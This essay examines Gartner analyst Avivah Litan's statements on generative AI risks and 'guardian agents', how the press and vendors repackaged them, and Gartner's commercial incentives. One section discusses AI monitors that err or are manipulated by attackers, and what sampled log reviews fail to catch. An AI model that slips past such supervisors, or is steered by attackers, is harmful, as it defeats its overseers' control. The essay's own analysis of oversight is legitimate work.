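The 2029 forecast will be the hardest to judge, because a company may keep paying for a system it no longer needs, or drop one for reasons unrelated to guardian agents. Litan told IT Brew that guardian agents would be very "disruptive" for existing security vendors, and that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point were buying companies that were moving into the field. The purchases suggest that established vendors take the market seriously. They also mean that customers could get guardian agents as an extra feature from a vendor they already use, and retire few of their existing systems.

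### Who supervises the supervisors

ITPro's *Enterprises are worried about agentic AI security risks* raised the obvious objection in its headline, which described Gartner's answer to the risk as "just adding more AI agents". The article reported the June release without developing the objection, which deserves an answer. A protector needs to see other agents' work and have the power to stop it, so a company that installs one adds another powerful program that can go wrong. AI supervisors do make mistakes, and attackers can manipulate them.

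The Market Guide argued for more supervision than AI vendors were offering. It said companies should have a layer of guardian agents independent of any one AI platform, because a vendor's safeguards cover only its own systems. If a dental clinic's agent ran on Microsoft's cloud and negotiated with a wholesaler's agent on Google's, neither company could see the whole transaction.

This is a good reason to want an outside supervisor, but setting one up is hard. The guide acknowledged that platforms lacked standard interfaces for connecting one. Orchid Security adds in its article that a gateway, a single checkpoint through which agents' traffic is supposed to pass, works only if the traffic goes through it. In early 2026 the guide still described deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", but Litan told IT Brew that any company embracing AI agents needed guardian agents.

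The guide addresses this objection, warning that without independent safeguards, supervisory agents "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". It calls for real-time monitoring of guardian agents and "immutable, timestamped logs". According to OneReach.ai, the guide also calls for each guardian agent to have its own identity and limited permissions, filters on its inputs and outputs, and limits on how much it can do, with a way to undo its actions.

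These are sensible precautions. If the clinics' protector held fifty payments in an hour, monitoring would reveal the surge, a limit could stop it from holding more, and the log would show which rule it had applied. Reviewing one supervisor is also much less work than reviewing every agent it watches, so adding a supervising agent can reduce people's workload.

A log is less useful for finding what a supervisor has missed. Suppose a guardian agent checks 10,000 actions a day, blocks 100 and lets 9,900 through, of which 20 should have been blocked. Reviewing the 100 blocked actions won't reveal those 20. An employee who reads 100 random entries from the 9,900 has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of them. After five days the chance rises to about 64%, but by then 100 bad actions have gone through.

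The reply also leaves open who watches the monitoring system. If another AI system does, the same question arises about that one. *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, by the same anonymous author as the notes, proposes ending this chain of monitors with a simple guardian agent that people audit on a fixed schedule. That is probably the right answer, but it again relies on human reviewers, whom Litan considered too slow, although they would only check a sample after the fact.

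The reply also leaves open who is responsible when both an agent and its supervisor fail. OneReach.ai notes that the blame could fall on the platform's vendor, the supervisor's vendor or the company's own engineers, and that the law does not yet settle the question. It also warns that each extra layer adds cost and complexity, which can outweigh the benefit. It prefers to give agents narrower permissions from the start so that they need less supervision. OneReach.ai sells a platform built on that idea, but the advice is sound and would have helped at Binance.

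Litan's argument assumes that agents will act quickly and freely, but companies could choose to restrict them. The dental clinics, for example, could let an order for gloves wait until the clerk is back from lunch. Many companies may end up restricting their agents anyway. In the release that quoted Varma, Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents after incidents expose gaps in their governance.

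## How the press and vendors used her remarks

Gartner reserves much of its research for paying clients, so other people mostly know Litan's views from press releases, news articles and reports that software vendors give away. Her answers in an interview are new evidence of what she thought, but copies of a press release add none, however many sites publish them.

### One release, many articles

Gartner allowed journalists to use material from its April 2023 Q&A "with proper attribution" and gave them a contact for interviews with Litan. A reporter could therefore quote her at length without speaking to her. This is normal for a press release, but readers can't always tell when a quote came from one.

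In Technology Record's *The Last Word* (2023), Alice Chambers credited Litan's quotations to a Q&A on Gartner's website and sent readers there for the rest. Security World Market's *Trust and security are essential for the future of generative AI* repeated long passages of the Q&A almost word for word. FutureCFO turned the same answers into reported speech, with "she advised" and "she added", and never mentioned the Q&A, so its readers could easily have thought that Litan had spoken to the site. It also credited some of the answers to Gartner and some to Litan, although all of them were hers.

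*The 5 biggest risks of generative AI, according to an expert* didn't mention the Q&A either. Litan had listed five risks without ranking them or suggesting there were no others, but in the headline they became the five biggest. The writer also added material that wasn't in the Q&A, such as a fake Drake and the Weeknd song and Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The copyright section doesn't quote Litan, but a reader who trusts the headline will attribute it to her too.

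The June 2025 release on guardian agents spread in the same way. Gartner (2025) posted an Australian version a day after the American one. The news site Al Bawaba reposted Gartner's text and labeled it a press release. Technology Decisions' *Guardian agents will support trustworthy AI* (2025) reproduced nearly all of it, with credit to Gartner, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Guardian AI Agents Poised to Take 15% of Agentic AI Market* repeated the forecast, the poll and a quotation from Litan. Watson's *Guardian agents set to secure 15% of AI market by 2030* (2025) appeared in the American, British and Asian editions of SecurityBrief, so a search engine may list this one article as three results.

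Counting reposts as separate coverage overstates how much independent attention Litan received. The reposts do show that editors thought their readers would be interested, but they don't strengthen the case for guardian agents, because reposting a claim doesn't test it. If Gartner had miscounted its webinar poll, every copy would have contained the same mistake.

### What reporters got by asking

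Litan also gave original interviews to outlets including SiliconANGLE, Computerworld, TechRadar and IT Brew. In one of them she described prompts that failed six weeks after launch, and the reporter included other people's experiences alongside hers. Ritu Jyoti, an analyst at the rival firm IDC, told SiliconANGLE that hallucinations came up with every client she spoke to. Michael Schmidt of the software company DataRobot said that almost every customer he had talked to had built some sort of bot, but either couldn't put it into production or had struggled to. Both worked for firms that sold help with AI, so they too had an interest in the problem, but they drew on their own clients' experience, which added evidence that reposts of Litan's remarks could not.

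In interviews after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Litan asked which agency would enforce it and what the penalties would be. Jyoti thought the United States was not necessarily behind its allies on AI rules. Litan disagreed, because the European Union's planned AI Act was clearer about which companies it covered.

In IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), Litan spoke much more plainly than in Gartner's releases. She said guardian agents make sure that other agents "stay on track, do what they're told" and don't fall under an attacker's control. She said the traditional security companies' guardian agents were largely underdeveloped, a useful warning to buyers that the June 2025 release had not included. IT Brew kept her spoken remarks separate from what she and her colleagues had written in the Market Guide. But it quoted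 nobody outside Gartner, so her claim that every company embracing agents needs guardian agents went unchallenged.

Trade sites published some of her text without an interview or a press release. In *Mitigate Emerging Risks and Security Threats from AI Agents*, the Middle Eastern site Security MEA ran an explanation of agent risks credited to Litan. The article still contains "see Innovation Insight: AI Agents", which looks like a cross-reference to another Gartner report, so the site probably printed an extract from Gartner's research.

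Most of these outlets write for people who buy, sell or manage technology. Their coverage shows that Litan was a familiar voice in that trade, but not how often national newspapers, broadcasters or news agencies quoted her on AI, or whether the general public noticed her remarks.

### Where her meaning changed

On the day the Q&A came out, My TechDecisions published *Should IT Block the Use of ChatGPT, Generative AI Tools?* (Comeau, 2023), which said that blocking ChatGPT altogether was "a viable option, according to Gartner". Litan had mentioned blocking once, in a list of existing security tools that could help companies deal with unsanctioned use, where she said that firewalls "can block enterprise user access".

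Comeau's reading has some basis, since a company that bans ChatGPT could enforce the ban with a firewall, and Litan didn't object to that. But "viable" suggests that she had considered a complete ban and found it reasonable, which she doesn't say in the Q&A. Much of her other advice, such as reviewing the chatbot's output, would be pointless if employees couldn't use one.

Gartner's other advice also favored alternatives to a ban. Comeau himself reported that Jason Wong, another Gartner analyst, wanted IT leaders to monitor use and talk to employees instead of denying them the technology outright. Gartner's *Your 7 Biggest Questions About ChatGPT, Answered* recommended a company policy over blocking. A month after publication, Comeau added that Apple, Amazon and Samsung had started to block ChatGPT. This showed large companies considered blocking viable, but it wasn't evidence that Litan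 did.

The article on the five biggest risks interpreted the same Q&A in nearly the opposite way, reporting that Litan didn't think organizations should stop exploring generative AI. That is closer to what she meant, but she hadn't quite said it, and her indirect answer to the question about a pause could be read either way.

In 2025, the wording inside quotation marks also changed. CIO&Leader's *Guardian Agents Set to Secure AI’s Future, Says Gartner* quoted Litan as saying that guardian agents "act as AI's safety net", spotting anomalies and stepping in "before damage is done". The sentence before this quotation matches Gartner's release exactly, but the release doesn't mention a safety net. It quotes her as saying that guardian agents balance "runtime decision making with risk management", where "runtime" means while an agent is working. That wording is hard to follow, but it describes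 a trade-off. The CIO&Leader version is a promise that guardian agents will act in time, which even a well-designed one can't guarantee.

Rocking Robots' *Gartner forecasts 10-15% market share for guardian agents in agentic AI* changed the same sentence differently. In its version, guardian agents use runtime decision-making to reduce risk, so the sentence no longer describes a trade-off. Perhaps both sites paraphrased an awkward sentence and left the quotation marks in place. Gartner's Australian posting has a slightly different headline from the American one, so there may also be a regional version with different quotations. Unless one turns up, there isn't enough evidence to quote the safety net line as Litan's.

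CIO&Leader also changed the meaning of a Gartner figure. It reported that 52% of "early adopters" used agents for internal functions such as IT and HR, but the figure also covered planned uses, so it could include people who had no agents yet.

### Similar warnings from her colleagues

Readers can also mistakenly credit Litan with warnings that other Gartner analysts gave. In May 2023, Gartner published six ChatGPT risks that Ron Friedmann had identified for legal and compliance leaders (Gartner, 2023). Like Litan, he covered false answers, private data, copyright and cybercrime, but he did not include deepfakes, and he listed bias and consumer protection as separate risks. On consumer protection, he warned that a business could break the law by failing to tell customers that they were talking to a bot.

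Campus Technology's *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) repeated Friedmann's list under a headline about six generative AI risks, so it is easy to confuse with the article on Litan's five. Friedmann's release had warned that text typed into ChatGPT might become training data "if chat history is not disabled". Campus Technology changed this to "without the proper safeguards", which left out how readers could reduce the risk.

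Litan and Friedmann, both Gartner analysts, gave similar warnings, but they probably didn't reach them independently. Litan said users had to scrutinize outputs to ensure that they "don't infringe on copyright or IP rights". Friedmann told companies to require users to scrutinize any output to ensure that it "doesn't infringe on copyright or IP rights". According to Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs*, teams of analysts develop the firm's positions together and review one another's work. This may catch errors, but it also makes agreement between Gartner analysts weaker confirmation than agreement between Litan and someone at another firm.

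That August, Gartner (2023) published a survey of 249 senior risk executives. It found that 66% named the mass availability of generative AI as an emerging risk, one percentage point behind the possible failure of suppliers and other third parties. In the release, Gartner research director Ran Xu warned about confidential data, copyright and hackers. The survey gives Litan's warnings only limited support, because it measured what executives worried about, not what had gone wrong. Gartner ran it in May 2023, after weeks of press coverage of warnings like hers, and some of the executives may have been repeating what they had read.

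### Gartner's interest in the products she recommended

Gartner coined the term "guardian agent", as IT Brew noted. Litan and Plummer wrote a report on guardian agents in April 2025, and Gartner advertised their May webinar as explaining how vendors "must innovate" to meet a "rapidly growing market need". The market forecast and the Market Guide followed. Litan also helped clients decide which technology suppliers could best support their AI governance and security projects, a question Gartner's profile of her listed among the top issues she helped them with.

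Vendors used this research to sell their products. Markup AI's *Guardians of the Future* offers the April 2025 report with the message that customers "need AI guardian agents". AgilePoint's *AI agents scale fast. Governance doesn't* offers the Market Guide free and notes that it includes AgilePoint. Palo Alto Networks promotes Litan's AI TRiSM guide. Gartner calls such copies reprints and sells companies the right to share them.

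In September 2025, Litan and two colleagues named the security vendor Zenity a "Cool Vendor" in AI TRiSM for agents, in a report that CIO Influence (2025) cited. Zenity (2025) announced the award under the words "Market Validation" and presented it as proof that enterprises needed such products. Gartner had created the AI TRiSM category, so its award was not independent proof that the category was necessary.

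Gartner's incentives are a concern even if everyone involved is honest. An analyst could sincerely conclude either that most companies need only limit what their agents can reach, or that they need guardian agents. Gartner has more to sell after the second conclusion, because buyers want help choosing a product, and vendors want advice, exhibition space at Gartner's conferences and reprints. After the first, it has no new type of product to define, no vendors to list and no guide for them to reprint. Vendors add another bias, because they will pay to distribute a report that recommends their kind of product but are unlikely to pay for one that recommends waiting. Someone who gets Gartner's research only from vendors will therefore see a slanted selection.

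Gartner has detailed rules against improper influence. Under the *Ombuds FAQs*, analysts and their managers can't own stock in companies or sectors they cover. Vendors can't buy coverage, and analysts aren't supposed to consider whether a vendor is a client when deciding whom to cover. Nobody may use Gartner's research to endorse a product or criticize a competitor. A separate office investigates complaints and reports to the firm's general counsel, not to its business units. Vendors may sometimes have between four hours and a week to check a draft for factual errors.

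These are serious protections against an analyst favoring one vendor over another. They do much less to counter the incentive to find a new type of product necessary, because an analyst who owns no stock still works for a firm that sells research on that product. Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* claims that the firm has "no vested interest" in whether a particular technology succeeds. This is fair insofar as Gartner doesn't sell or install technology, but too strong for a category that Gartner named and covers.

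A better defense is that Gartner reports earning the "vast majority" of its revenue from technology users, who can cancel their contracts if its advice wastes their money. But the rest could still include a lot of vendor money. Even a fifth of the $5.1 billion that Gartner earned from research and advice in 2025 would be about $1 billion. Users may also struggle to notice bad security advice, because a company that bought an unnecessary guardian agent and had no incidents might conclude that the agent worked.

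In the standard notice on *利用模型护栏规范GenAI的行为和输出* (2024), a Chinese-language report on guardrails for generative AI, Gartner describes its research as opinions that readers shouldn't take as statements of fact. Vendors tend to omit that caution from their advertisements, as Zenity did when it talked of validation.

Some evidence in Litan's own work suggests she was not simply promoting a market. Her Market Guide described deployments as mainly prototypes or pilots, and Gartner appears to have lowered its forecast for guardian agents within a year. A firm interested only in selling the category would have had little reason to do either. But an analyst can be candid about details and still overestimate how many companies need the product.

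Gartner's record of forecasts would be a better test. If its forecasts for new product categories are unbiased, about as many should turn out too low as too high. If they were also independent, the chance of 17 or more out of 20 being too high would be only about 1 in 800. Enthusiasm alone might make analysts too optimistic, so the comparison should include forecasters who sell nothing to vendors. A test for favoritism could compare how often Gartner lists paying and non-paying vendors with similar products and sales. Outsiders could check the forecasts using old press releases, but only Gartner has the customer records needed to test for favoritism.
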